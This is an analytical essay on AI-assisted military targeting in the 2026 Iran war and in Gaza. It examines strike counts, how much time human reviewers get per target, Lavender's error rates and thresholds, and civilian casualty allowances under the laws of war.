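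Cooper's total makes 5,000 very unlikely. If US forces had struck 5,000 targets by 4 March, they would have struck only about 500 in the following week, or 70 a day, before returning to nearly 300 a day. If they struck 2,000 in the first four days, the following week comes to about 500 a day, which fits the other figures much better. The true total for those four days could be somewhat above 2,000, since Stanley counted only strikes that Maven enabled. Stanley also did not specify, in the declaration as AFP quotes it, that the count covered the first 96 hours of the war.

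The claim about Grok is even weaker. In the passages that AFP quotes, Stanley credits Maven with the 2,000 strikes and separately states that Grok is used within Maven and has made operations more efficient, but does not attribute the 2,000 targets to Grok. The government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war, so Claude may have helped produce target lists in the opening days. The declaration was also meant to persuade a court that xAI's data centre matters to national security, so the government had a reason to stress Grok's usefulness.

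### How much of the pace comes from AI

Past wars in Gaza offer a partial test, because the army fought three of them before it had the Gospel.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 | +972 Magazine |
| Gaza, 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 | +972 Magazine |
| Gaza, 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 | +972 Magazine |
| Gaza, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 | +972 Magazine |
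| Gaza, to 10 November 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 | +972 Magazine |
| Iran, first 38 days, 2026 | over 13,000 | 38 | 342 | Klare |

The Israeli army used the Gospel in 2021 but struck fewer targets a day than in 2012. It also ran short of worthwhile targets after ten days. The large increase came in 2023, when Israel's war aims and its rules on what to strike had changed as well. Half of the 2,687 targets struck in the first five days were what the army calls power targets, which include high-rise blocks and public buildings. Officers told +972 Magazine that the army had also begun to mark the homes of junior Hamas members, which it had not regularly done before. Each of these decisions would have lengthened the target list even if analysts had compiled it by hand.

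Software probably did more to sustain the bombing than to start it. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. In earlier wars, such a shortage had eventually slowed the bombing. This time the army averaged about 410 targets a day over the next month, modestly below the 537 a day of the first five days. Ben Daniel concludes that AI supplied the means for what Israel's leaders already intended. The timing supports part of that claim, but no published count separates targets first suggested by software from those that came from troops on the ground, older files or analysts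 working without it.

Omand emphasizes policy: "human beings are setting the rules of engagement". Abraham and Szor (2026) interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, for the documentary *‘NAZA’*, and attribute the scale of the killing to orders and policies. But policy and software work together, because an order to strike every junior member at home has little effect if intelligence staff can find only a few dozen homes a week.

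The Iran war has no earlier campaign to compare it with. Without naming a system, Cooper said that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans make the final decisions. Pigman only assumes that Maven was central to the campaign's pace. The United States also had plenty of aircraft and missiles, and a stock of potential Iranian targets that long predated the war. A former defence intelligence analyst cited by Woodcock and Dorsey put that stock in the hundreds of thousands, but analysts had fully developed only a small fraction. People had compiled these records, though software could draw on them quickly.

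On the day Cooper announced 5,500 targets, President Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target". US forces struck about 7,500 more over the next four weeks. Trump may have been wrong, and mobile launchers and repaired sites would have provided some new targets. The later strikes are also what one would expect from a system that processes each day's damage reports and immediately proposes another list of targets.

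Neither armed force has published the share of nominations that people reject, which would be the most useful number for judging the human review. The closest figure comes from Kochavi, who said that the army attacked about half of the machine's targets in 2021. But the other half may include targets that reviewers rejected, targets that commanders approved but lacked the aircraft to hit, and targets that no one had reviewed by the time the war ended.

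## How much time each target gets

A simple division gives the average time that people can spend on each target:

Review time per target = (reviewers × working minutes each) ÷ targets examined

A hypothetical staff of ten reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift, would have 7,200 minutes a day between them. US forces struck roughly 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, which would leave the reviewers 7.2 minutes for each. The daily average over the first 38 days was 342 targets, which would leave about 21 minutes for each. GZERO Media (2026) reports an account by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. If the ten reviewers had to check all 5,000, they would have 86 seconds for each.

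At 1,000 targets an hour, the same ten people would have 36 seconds for each target. The 20-person Maven team that Probasco describes would have 72 seconds, even if all 20 did nothing else.

These figures overstate the time available for each target, because they don't subtract time for meals, briefings and handovers, or for reviewing targets that are then rejected. If reviewers reject half of the targets they see, 1,000 strikes require 2,000 reviews, and the time for each review falls from 7.2 minutes to 3.6.

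Wolf points out that giving an operator longer on each target means either processing fewer targets or using more operators. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets a day would take 42 reviewers instead of ten, a modest number for a large armed force. Adding commanders to approve strikes is harder. One commander who personally approved 342 strikes in a 12-hour shift would have about two minutes for each, however many analysts had worked on the files.

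### The report of 20 seconds

The best-known figure for an actual review is 20 seconds, from Abraham's article on Lavender, which +972 Magazine published in April 2024. The source is "B.", one of the article's six anonymous sources. In a longer quotation on the news site Common Dreams, B. said that staff at first checked the machine's output for mistakes, but later checked only that the target was a man, which they could tell from the voice. B. reported doing dozens of these checks a day.

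Listening for a male voice could only catch women listed by mistake, since the armed groups had no known female operatives. But B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and a reviewer using this check would approve all of those. Spending five minutes on the check would not have helped, though trying to find out who was speaking might have.

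The IDF rejected the account in a reply to the Guardian, saying that analysts must examine each target independently. It said that before a strike it considers the structure, its surroundings, nearby civilians and critical infrastructure, and chooses the munition accordingly. Neither this reply nor the IDF's longer statement, last updated in October 2026, gives a time for any step, though all of this would surely take longer than 20 seconds.

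Some of this work may have been done outside the 20 seconds B. described. Once B. had confirmed that the target was a man, permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage". The 20 seconds therefore cover the decision that a person was a lawful target, but not the time spent estimating civilian deaths. Agenjo (2024), in *Lavender Unveiled*, quotes this qualification but does not discuss it when arguing that the system sidelined human judgement. Retellings have also presented the 20 seconds as a limit. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, write that some soldiers reportedly had only 20 seconds to validate a target. B. described a personal habit, and nothing in the quoted remarks suggests that the army imposed it.

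Human Rights Watch wrote in September 2024 that it had not been possible to document when and where the army used these tools, and Wolf uses the reported practice only as an illustration because the facts are disputed. B.'s testimony is good evidence that at least one officer worked this way, but weak evidence of the average time spent on each target.

Checking all 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked would have taken about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. The hypothetical team of ten could do the short checks in under two days and the long ones in 154 days. A team of 200 could do the long ones in about eight days. The army's targeting division had hundreds of staff, so half-hour checks were not obviously infeasible, though those staff had other targets to work on. The number of people on the list who were actually checked is unknown.

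Lack of time does not fully explain B.'s practice either. Fifty checks of 20 seconds take less than 17 minutes, a small part of a working day even for someone with other duties. Another officer Abraham interviewed said that junior suspects were not worth the manpower and time, and that the army was willing to live with the errors. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests other causes: analysts' fatigue, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking). If the second officer is right, the army chose how much scrutiny a junior suspect deserved, and more reviewers might not have changed that choice.

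### What an average leaves out

Several people usually work on each target's file. If an analyst, an intelligence officer, a lawyer and a commander spend five minutes each, the target gets 20 minutes of attention in total. That may be better than 20 minutes from one person if the four check different things, and worse if each assumes that someone else has checked the sources.

The US campaign against the Islamic State had many such layers. Beckett (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting*, interviewed five officers who knew the process. One said that a target passed through at least seven bodies. Another said that different bodies repeated the intelligence review, the choice of weapon and the estimate of civilian harm. Approving the weapon could take weeks, and a general recalled several days of coordination for each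 target. The staff eventually created a faster route that took as little as three hours.

Those are elapsed times, and a file that waits three weeks for a signature gets no extra scrutiny. A fall in approval time from days to minutes therefore doesn't show how much human examination the force has given up. Beckett, who was arguing for faster targeting, regarded much of the vetting as redundant. Some of it probably was, but a second casualty estimate by a separate team can catch a mistake in the first.

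Not all the time spent working on a file goes to examining it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalling that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and about 3% analysing it. On that estimate, an hour's work included less than two minutes of analysis, so a reviewer who gets seven minutes with the data already assembled could do more analysis than staff used to do in an hour. Cukor was speaking loosely and had reason to think well of Maven. Analysts who gather evidence by hand also learn what is missing from it, which is harder to notice in a finished file.

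A former Israeli military leader told the Washington Post about a similar time saving. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, image recognition cut a week's work to 30 minutes by searching years of satellite pictures for tiny changes that might reveal a buried launcher or a new tunnel. The 30 minutes appears to cover only the search. An analyst still had to vet the result before a senior officer added it to the target bank, the army's stock of targets ready to strike.

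Targets also differ in how much time they need. If 900 of the day's 1,000 targets are easy, such as tanks in open country, and take two minutes each, the ten reviewers have 5,400 minutes left for the other 100, or 54 minutes each. Giving the hard cases more time is a sensible way to use limited staff, and it fits Wolf's view that extra checks do more good where false identifications are more common. But someone has to sort the easy cases from the hard ones, and a family house mistaken for an easy case will get only two minutes.

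### Work done in advance

A target struck on the first day of a war may have been studied for months. The Washington Post investigation, as quoted by Slashdot, found that Israel's first strikes after 7 October 2023 drew on a database of home addresses, tunnels and other infrastructure that the army had compiled over years. When the target bank ran low, the Gospel quickly produced hundreds more targets, according to the NZ Herald's republished version of the investigation. A strike based on a file built up over years could therefore count the same in the daily totals as a strike a month later based on a file from that week.

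Arab News' *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* quotes a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 that imagines 80,000 targets produced before combat and 1,500 new ones on each day of the war. If the ten hypothetical reviewers worked their 12-hour shifts on 250 days before the war, they would have 22.5 minutes for each of the 80,000 targets. Once fighting began, they would have 4.8 minutes for each of the 1,500 new ones, with no time left for further work on the original 80,000.

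They would have to do some, because part of the work cannot be finished early.

| Question | What staff can settle in advance | What they must check close to the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The building's coordinates, or the evidence that a person belongs to an armed group | Whether this is that building, or the person at this location is the one on the list |
| Current use | What the place is and how the enemy has used it | Whether the rockets or fighters are still there |
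| Civilians present | The usual number of residents and the location of nearby hospitals and schools | Who is inside or close by now |
| Weapon and timing | A munition that suits the structure and an hour when few people are about | Whether that weapon is available and the hour is still suitable |
| Proportionality | A provisional estimate of the harm and the advantage | Whether the harm is still acceptable if either estimate has changed |

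For a railway bridge in open country, nearly all of this work can happen in peacetime, and the late check may take a minute. For a wanted person, most of the work comes late, because the force must still locate the person and, as Wolf notes, confirm their identity. In B.'s example of the borrowed phone, the failure occurs at this later stage, and more work on the owner's file beforehand could not have prevented it.

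Even when the number of strikes is the same, the time available for each new target depends heavily on how much work was done in advance. Suppose that 300 of a day's 342 targets have complete files and need five minutes of late checks each. That takes 1,500 minutes and leaves 5,700 for the other 42, or more than two hours each. If all 342 are new, the reviewers are back to 21 minutes each, in which to complete every row of the table.

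A dynamic target, such as a lorry carrying rockets, may not leave time for a two-hour review even when staff are available. Reviewers cannot save idle time for later, so each target gets the least time when many appear together. If 60 appear within an hour and all ten reviewers are on duty, each target gets ten minutes of review, whatever the average for the day. If a target is wholly unexpected, reviewers also have no earlier work on it to use.

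### The public record of review times

Most of the available figures are recollections, goals or results from exercises. Beckett's interviews concern a slower process in an earlier war. Manson describes a US army artillery targeter using Maven who came to click "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on the screen, but GZERO Media's summary doesn't include the time spent on each target or the share rejected.

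Shoker and Dorsey discuss a Pentagon report that AI tools cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% in an army exercise. The percentage alone does not show how long the review took. A 97% cut would reduce a one-hour task to less than two minutes and a ten-hour task to 18 minutes. Shoker and Dorsey add that nobody has independently verified the claim and that saving time does not necessarily make the result more accurate.

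Figures for the number of reviewers are also scarce. CSIS infers that Maven has roughly 80,000 users but does not estimate how many of them examine targets. The same Pentagon report says the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which works to reduce harm to civilians, had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine at the end of that year. Those who left may never have reviewed individual strikes, so their departure may not change the number of reviewers in the formula.

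To measure review time properly, an investigator would need to know how many reviewers were on duty, when each one opened and approved a file, and what they consulted. The investigator would also need the rejected nominations and a separate count of planned and dynamic targets. According to Probasco, Maven carries a strike request digitally from the analyst through the chain of command, so it should be technically possible to log most of this. The individual times would be more useful than the mean, because ten reviewers who averaged 21 minutes over 342 targets could have spent 50 minutes on each of 142 targets and 20 seconds on each of the other 200.

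## Approving categories of targets in advance

A military force can shorten the review of each target by doing part of the legal assessment once for a whole class of targets. Commanders and lawyers decide that the class may be attacked, specialists choose the features that identify its members, and someone sets how closely a possible target must match those features. Reviewers then check only whether each new one fits. Armies did this long before software could do the matching, and hardly anyone objects when the class is tanks or uniformed troops.

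### Forces declared hostile

Under US rules of engagement, units may always defend themselves against a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. Once a force has been declared hostile, units may also attack members who have done nothing threatening, because the basis for the attack "shifts from conduct to status", according to the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020). Members who surrender, or who cannot fight because of wounds or sickness, remain protected.

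The US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) reproduces instructions for soldiers from an Army study of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. In one example, an unarmed enemy soldier sees an American and only stares. The instruction is to shoot, because the man belongs to a hostile force. The decision may take a second, but it still involves checking one person, since the American can see the man's uniform and whether he is surrendering.

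The declaration does not by itself make anyone a lawful target. The handbook's definition covers "any civilian, paramilitary or military force", so lawyers still have to establish that IHL permits attacks on members of the force the order names. US rules restrict who may make the declaration.

Governments can also widen a class of targets by order. The Hill reported that in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed a directive allowing US forces to target a broader range of people in strikes, beyond the senior leaders of terrorist organisations. Members of a wider class are harder to identify, because intelligence services usually know less about a group's junior members than about its leaders.

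### A precaution for each stage

The table follows the stages into which Wolf divides target verification.

| Stage | The decision | The precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which class the force may attack | Settle who counts as a member before anyone builds a list |
| Method | Whether soldiers, analysts or software will sort people and objects | Compare how often each method marks civilians, and use the more accurate one where feasible |
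| Features | Which signs count as evidence of membership, and how many a person must show | Measure how often those signs point to civilians, and set the threshold accordingly |
| Classification | Whether this person or object belongs to the class | Have a person look for mistakes, preferably with evidence the software did not use |
| Identification and location | Whether the person at this place is the one on the list | Test how often the tracking goes wrong, and confirm identity |

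A mistake at the last stage can undo careful work at all the others. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war because planners had mistaken it for another building, not because anyone had classified an embassy as a military objective.

Wolf points out that a force using software like Lavender must both classify people as targets and identify them. A soldier who meets a uniformed enemy only has to classify the person, while a team hunting a named commander only has to identify someone it has already classified. Such software marks people from records and the force must find them later, so an error at either step can kill a civilian.

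The hardest part of approving a category is choosing the features that define it. Carrying ammunition for an armed group is itself conduct that makes a person a target. Soldiers are targets because they belong to an army, and a uniform is only evidence of that. The signs reported for Lavender, such as sharing a chat group with a militant or often changing phones, are also indirect evidence of membership. A uniform is reliable evidence when the army enforces its dress rules. The Lavender signs are less reliable, because members of armed groups try to look like everyone else and civilians in a war zone have their own reasons to change phones and addresses.

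Weak signs can add up to strong evidence. In Wolf's example, someone who shows all ten signs has a 90% chance of being a member, and someone who shows nine has perhaps an 80% or 75% chance, depending on which sign is missing. A force that uses such signs has to decide how many are enough.

### The reported approvals in Gaza

In Israel's earlier wars, according to Abraham, the army used the term "human target" for a senior operative whom it could kill at home even with civilians nearby. Officers cross-checked evidence of the person's rank, found their address and established when they were there. In The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), people who had developed targets in those wars said a legal adviser signed off on each individual. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, Abraham's sources said, the army designated all operatives of Hamas's military wing as human targets,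 whatever their rank.

At first, the army reportedly put several thousand people into its tracking programs: Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank operatives, and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. Members of the two fighting units would probably be lawful targets even on the ICRC's narrower view of membership. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army gave general approval to adopt Lavender's list, which consisted mostly of suspected junior operatives, and it eventually tracked everyone on the list.

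Officers also described a general practice of attacking these people at home. One said the army bombed homes "as a first option" because people were easier to find there. A fighter at home is still a lawful target, but Article 57 requires planners to choose methods that minimise civilian harm, and Wolf observes that striking people at home would appear to maximise it. With a standing preference for homes, planners choose the place of attack before anyone knows who lives there. According to UN figures cited by Abraham, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half, belonged to 1,340 families. This fits the officers' account, although the figures do not show why the army struck each home.

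The IDF told the Guardian that it "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. If officers carried out the individual checks that IDF procedures require, there was no general approval of the kind Abraham describes.

The IDF added that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets and that its legal policy on this did not change during the war. This is consistent with the officers' account that the army changed which members it pursued and how it identified them. The IDF's denial that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes also does not rule out that the army preferred to strike junior operatives there.

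### What a threshold decides

Abraham quotes the head of Unit 8200's AI centre as telling a university audience in 2023, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Whoever sets the threshold decides about everyone who scores above it, without knowing who they are. Lowering it adds names without anyone having to decide on each one.

Wolf illustrates the trade-off with an example in which 99% of the people who show every feature in a set are members of the group, but only half of the members show every feature. If the group has 1,000 members, a force that requires a full match marks about 505 people, five of them civilians, and misses 500 members. If the force also accepts a partial match, it marks another 375 people, 300 of them members. It then misses 200 members but marks 80 civilians in total.

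The longer list is still about 91% accurate, but one in five of the people added by the lower threshold is a civilian. A commander who knows only the list's average accuracy might refuse to approve the added group if they saw it separately.

B., the officer who described the 20-second checks, said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, while superiors shouted for more. At times a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defence workers. Most lawyers would regard a civil defence worker as a civilian, and a lawyer asked to approve civil defence workers as a class would have had to consider that question, but an officer can change a numerical threshold without anyone considering it. US rules allow only limited authorities to declare a force hostile, and a threshold that can add thousands of people as targets needs similar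 control.

The class of targets can also change before anyone sets a threshold. A source who worked with Lavender's data science team told Abraham that the training data included some civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives. If so, the software searched for people resembling a broader class than the one the lawyers had approved for attack.

Wolf's first precaution at this stage is to measure how often the chosen features mark civilians. The result helps determine which further precautions are feasible. If 200 of every 1,000 people marked are civilians, halving the error rate spares 100, which could justify a considerable delay, whereas if ten are civilians, halving it spares five. The measurement is valid only for the threshold and population tested, so the force has to repeat it when either changes. RUSI found no indication that the Israeli army had a process for correcting the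 model while using it.

### Where the 10% comes from

Lawyers who approve a category of targets in advance define who counts as a target, but the errors arise later, in judging whether a particular person fits that definition. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list did not belong there, and more careful legal work on the category would not have removed any of them.

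The 10% error rate comes from an army test, as Abraham's sources described it. Before the general approval, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. If the sample was 300 people, sampling error alone would allow a true error rate of about 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on the full list.

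The test's definition of a correct answer matters more. Affiliation with Hamas is broader than membership of its military wing, since Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed its police. Abraham's article elsewhere describes the 10% as people who were not in the military wing, so it is unclear which standard the checkers used. If they counted police officers with Hamas ties as correct results, the share of civilians on the list was higher than 10%.

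The size of the list gives some reason to suspect this. At 90% accuracy, 37,000 names would include 33,300 actual operatives. According to the Guardian, US and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at about 25,000 to 30,000 people. Members of Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender also marked, could account for the difference, and the estimates may have been too low. But a list that long would also have had to include nearly every operative.

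The list peaked at 37,000 people, and the threshold moved up and down. The sample can establish the error rate at the peak only if the army used the same threshold for both. The sample also tested only whether the marked person was affiliated with Hamas, so it does not measure how often the army later found the wrong person by following a phone that had changed hands. The figure of 3,700 therefore illustrates scale but does not estimate how many people the army killed by mistake, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

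### Doubt about one person

The United States long denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status like the one in Additional Protocol I. According to Lawfare, the 2016 version of the Pentagon's manual stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists", but the 2023 revision adopts a US presumption that is looser than the Protocol's. When the Department of Defense announced the change, it said commanders may still make timely decisions based on good-faith assessments.

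W. Hays Parks, a Pentagon lawyer who worked on drafts of the manual, had opposed the treaty's presumption because it "shifts the burden entirely" onto the attacking force, as the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* recounts. The manual had also warned that enemies would exploit the rule. These objections are strongest for soldiers under fire, who may die if they hesitate, and much weaker for a headquarters that has picked a junior suspect from a database and can choose when to strike.

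A score measures doubt as well as likelihood, so a force that sets a threshold decides in advance how much doubt it will accept about people it has not examined. Defenders of scoring could argue that a high score is itself evidence of membership and that the law does not require certainty. Even so, as with the forty buildings, someone still has to look at any evidence that could feasibly resolve the doubt about a particular person.

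A high accuracy rate for the population as a whole does little to remove the doubt about one person on a target list. If Lavender scored all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and wrongly marked 3,700, it correctly left out about 99.8% of the civilians, but a tenth of its list was still wrong because fighters were such a small part of the population.

### When a category check is enough

There are good reasons to decide some questions for a whole category of targets. Senior lawyers can spend weeks on whether an armed group's couriers are lawful targets, rather than leaving an analyst to decide at three in the morning, and everyone then applies the same rule. B. trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and grief and anger surely distort judgement. A fixed method is also easier to test than the individual judgements of a hundred analysts, and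 Wolf sees no inherent reason why software must mark more civilians as targets than people do.

These advantages concern the rule and how evenly people apply it, but they don't establish that a particular person fits it. Establishing that is usually the difficult part for members of armed groups, because attackers have to infer membership and it can end. One of Abraham's sources asked whether someone who used to be in Hamas, or who helps it without drawing a salary, counts as an operative. A score built from years of phone records may stay high long after a person has left.

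Checking a target against an approved category counts as individual verification if the check could show that the target is outside the category and the reviewer is free to reject it. An analyst who looks at a current image of a supposed tank, and could tell if it were actually a tractor, is verifying the target. The procedure that the IDF says its analysts must follow also counts as individual verification.

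Checking only that a marked person is male does not meet this test, because it cannot clear a civilian man. Suppose the software gives a man 85 points because he shares a chat group with a militant and has changed phones twice. A reviewer who confirms the score and hears a male voice has learned nothing about whether he is a fighter. By opening the messages, the reviewer may find that the group organises water deliveries for the street and that the man bought both phones after losing his home. If the reviewer can then take him off the list, the force has verified the person as well as the category. If he turns out to be a fighter, the force still has to confirm that he is the man in the house and find out who else is inside.

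## Casualty allowances set before the strike

Once a force has confirmed that a fighter is in a house, it still has to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill and judge whether that harm would be excessive. Some forces prepare part of this decision by setting a casualty allowance, which is a number of civilian deaths fixed beforehand. Staff or software estimate the deaths from a strike and compare the estimate with the allowance. The commander running the operation may approve the strike if the estimate is within the allowance; otherwise, the request goes to someone more senior.

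### How analysts estimate the harm

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) divides the US method into five levels. Analysts use tables of weapon effects to draw a hazard area around the aim point. If the area contains no civilian building or other protected object, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise they move up a level, with more refined analysis and tighter restrictions on the weapon. At level four, for example, the bomb must explode inside the target or underground, so that walls or earth absorb the fragments.

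Analysts estimate casualties only at level five. In outline, they multiply the floor space within range by the usual number of people per square metre, which they take from a table for that type of building and time of day, and then by the casualty factor, the share of occupants the weapon would harm. Suppose 1,000 square metres of flats are in range and the table lists three people per 100 square metres at night. That makes 30 people, and with a casualty factor of 0.4 the estimate is 12 casualties. If the table lists one person per 100 square metres at midday, the estimate falls to four. Analysts who have recent observations of the residents should use those instead of the table.

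The instruction lists many of the method's gaps. The method does not account for weapon malfunctions, passers-by, or secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition stored in the target.

A US strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how much these gaps can matter. Defense Daily recounts that the bomb killed two snipers on the second floor of a building but also set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. An accurate count of the residents would still have left the explosives out of the estimate.

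Population figures can also be badly out of date. Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that staff had used old census figures. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes similar data on Gaza that the Israeli army had posted online, apparently by mistake. The data divided the territory into 620 blocks and gave each a population consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army used the data, but thinks it came from systems for monitoring evacuation and projecting civilian harm. Gaza's 2.3 million residents would average about 3,700 per block, so a block total is a poor guide to how many people are in one house.

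The army also tracked mobile phones to see where people had gone, and officers told journalists that this influenced their choice of weapons. But Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, and a family that could not charge its phones might seem to have left when it was still at home. The IDF says it uses various assessment methods and intelligence to make its estimates as accurate as possible.

Comparing casualty estimates with actual deaths would show how reliable the estimates are. Garlasco said the Pentagon had not done this in his more than 20 years working on the subject. A Pentagon spokesman replied that it was generally impractical to isolate the effect of one estimation tool. Larry Lewis, who helped write a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said that predicted and actual harm differed. Without this comparison, a commander cannot know whether strikes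 estimated to kill 12 people usually kill five or 30.

### The US cut-off value

The US military called its allowance the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV). In BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, a former senior military lawyer describes it as "a way of deciding who can approve the attack", not whether to attack. A request could go to a regional commander, the defence secretary or the president, depending on the operation and the number of expected casualties.

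Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, gave Defense Daily a less protective account of the allowance's origin. On the first day of the Afghan war in 2001, a US drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer blocked the strike because four people near him might have been civilians. Omar escaped. Gersten said that Central Command, which ran the war, held a conference some months later to set numbers in advance, so that a commander who expected four civilian deaths under a limit of six could tell the lawyers to stand down. This is one officer's recollection, and he plainly resented the lawyers' role. But any such limit makes strikes within it easier to approve, while sending those above it to higher command for approval.

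Defense Daily dates the term NCV to 2011, but Adams (2017), an article by a US Air Force lawyer, cites an instruction from February 2009 that already used it. Numerical limits are older still. The table also draws on Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), which relied on anonymous defence officials.

| Operation | Reported limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
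| Iraq, 2003 invasion | 30 | Adams |
| Iraq, troop surge from 2007 | up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, 2009 | 1 | Adams |
| Afghanistan, 2010 | 9 | Military Times |
| Iraq, March 2015 | 0 | BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq and Syria, by April 2016 | up to 10 in several areas | Military Times |

These limits are not strictly comparable, partly because the US estimate, as Adams describes it, counts injuries as well as deaths. Limits also varied within a war. A limit of ten or more in the Iraqi city of Ramadi might apply to a single block for a few hours. Gersten said the limit was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. According to Defense Daily, the limit for most targets stayed at zero until the end of 2016. That is compatible with the Military Times account if the higher limits covered only a minority of targets.

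Sending a request to a higher commander did not always add much scrutiny. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a casualty limit of 15, and said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". But Gersten may have asked only when the case was strong, so having to ask could still have discouraged weaker requests.

A low limit could also block a lawful strike. Adams complains that US policy counted wounded fighters as non-combatants. Under a limit of zero, one wounded fighter lying beside a weapons store could prevent a second strike on the store until the defence secretary or the president approved it.

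The Pentagon stopped using the NCV in 2018 and removed it from its doctrine. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found the values "to be either effective or useful". The Pentagon still estimates casualties, and a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) includes a worksheet for doing so.

### The reported allowances in Gaza

Two of the Israeli intelligence officers whom Abraham interviewed for +972 Magazine described much higher allowances. According to the article's text in the AI Incident Database, the army decided in the first weeks of the war that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative marked by Lavender. It had previously allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants. On several occasions, it authorised killing more than 100 civilians in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander. Dawn quotes the officer known as B.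 on one such strike, against the commander of the Shuja'iya battalion on 2 December 2023: "we knew that we would kill over 100 civilians".

In December 2024 the New York Times reported an order from October 2023 that let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation says that mid-ranking officers had never before had such latitude, and that in earlier wars the air force could strike only when it knew no civilians would die. That restriction cannot have applied to every target, since Abraham's sources said the army could already kill senior operatives at home with civilians nearby.

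According to JTA, the army acknowledged to the New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but maintained that its means and methods had remained lawful. It had earlier told the Guardian that assessments of advantage and harm "are not made categorically". That leaves open whether it set a numerical limit, since an army could set a limit of 20 and still require a separate judgement on every strike below it.

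RUSI cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify such claims without access to the army's systems. The two investigations relied on insiders' accounts but reached nearly the same figure, and the army's admission that it changed its rules makes that figure more credible. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* notes that the New York Times also used the monitoring group's count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The count shows that strikes this deadly were common, but not how many deaths officers had expected or how important the targets were.

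### Two targets with the same estimate

Proportionality compares the expected harm with the military advantage of a particular attack, and a casualty allowance covers only the harm. Geoffrey Corn, a former US military lawyer, told BuzzFeed News that neither law nor doctrine contains a table in which a tank is worth two civilian casualties. French doctrine from CICDE (2014), the armed forces' joint doctrine centre, treats the casualty estimate as an aid to the decision-maker, who must still weigh the risk against the expected advantage.

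Suppose a commander may approve strikes with up to 15 expected civilian deaths and has two requests, each with an estimate of 12. One target is a command post in the basement of a block of flats, where officers are directing an attack that is about to overrun a town. The other is a junior fighter who guards a storehouse two days a week and is asleep in a similar block. Both requests are within the allowance. A reasonable commander might approve the first strike, but would find it very hard to justify 12 deaths to remove a part-time guard.

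If the allowance were ten, both requests would go to a general, who should also refuse the second and, at most, approve the first. Changing the allowance changes who decides without changing which strike is lawful. If the estimate for the command post rose to 16, that strike would need higher approval but might still be lawful. The strike on the guard could be excessive even with an estimate of three.

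Allowances that vary with a target's rank, as those reported in Gaza did, come closer to the legal test because rank is a rough guide to military value. But a junior fighter who is the only person able to repair a group's launchers may matter more in a given week than a senior officer who has lost contact with his unit.

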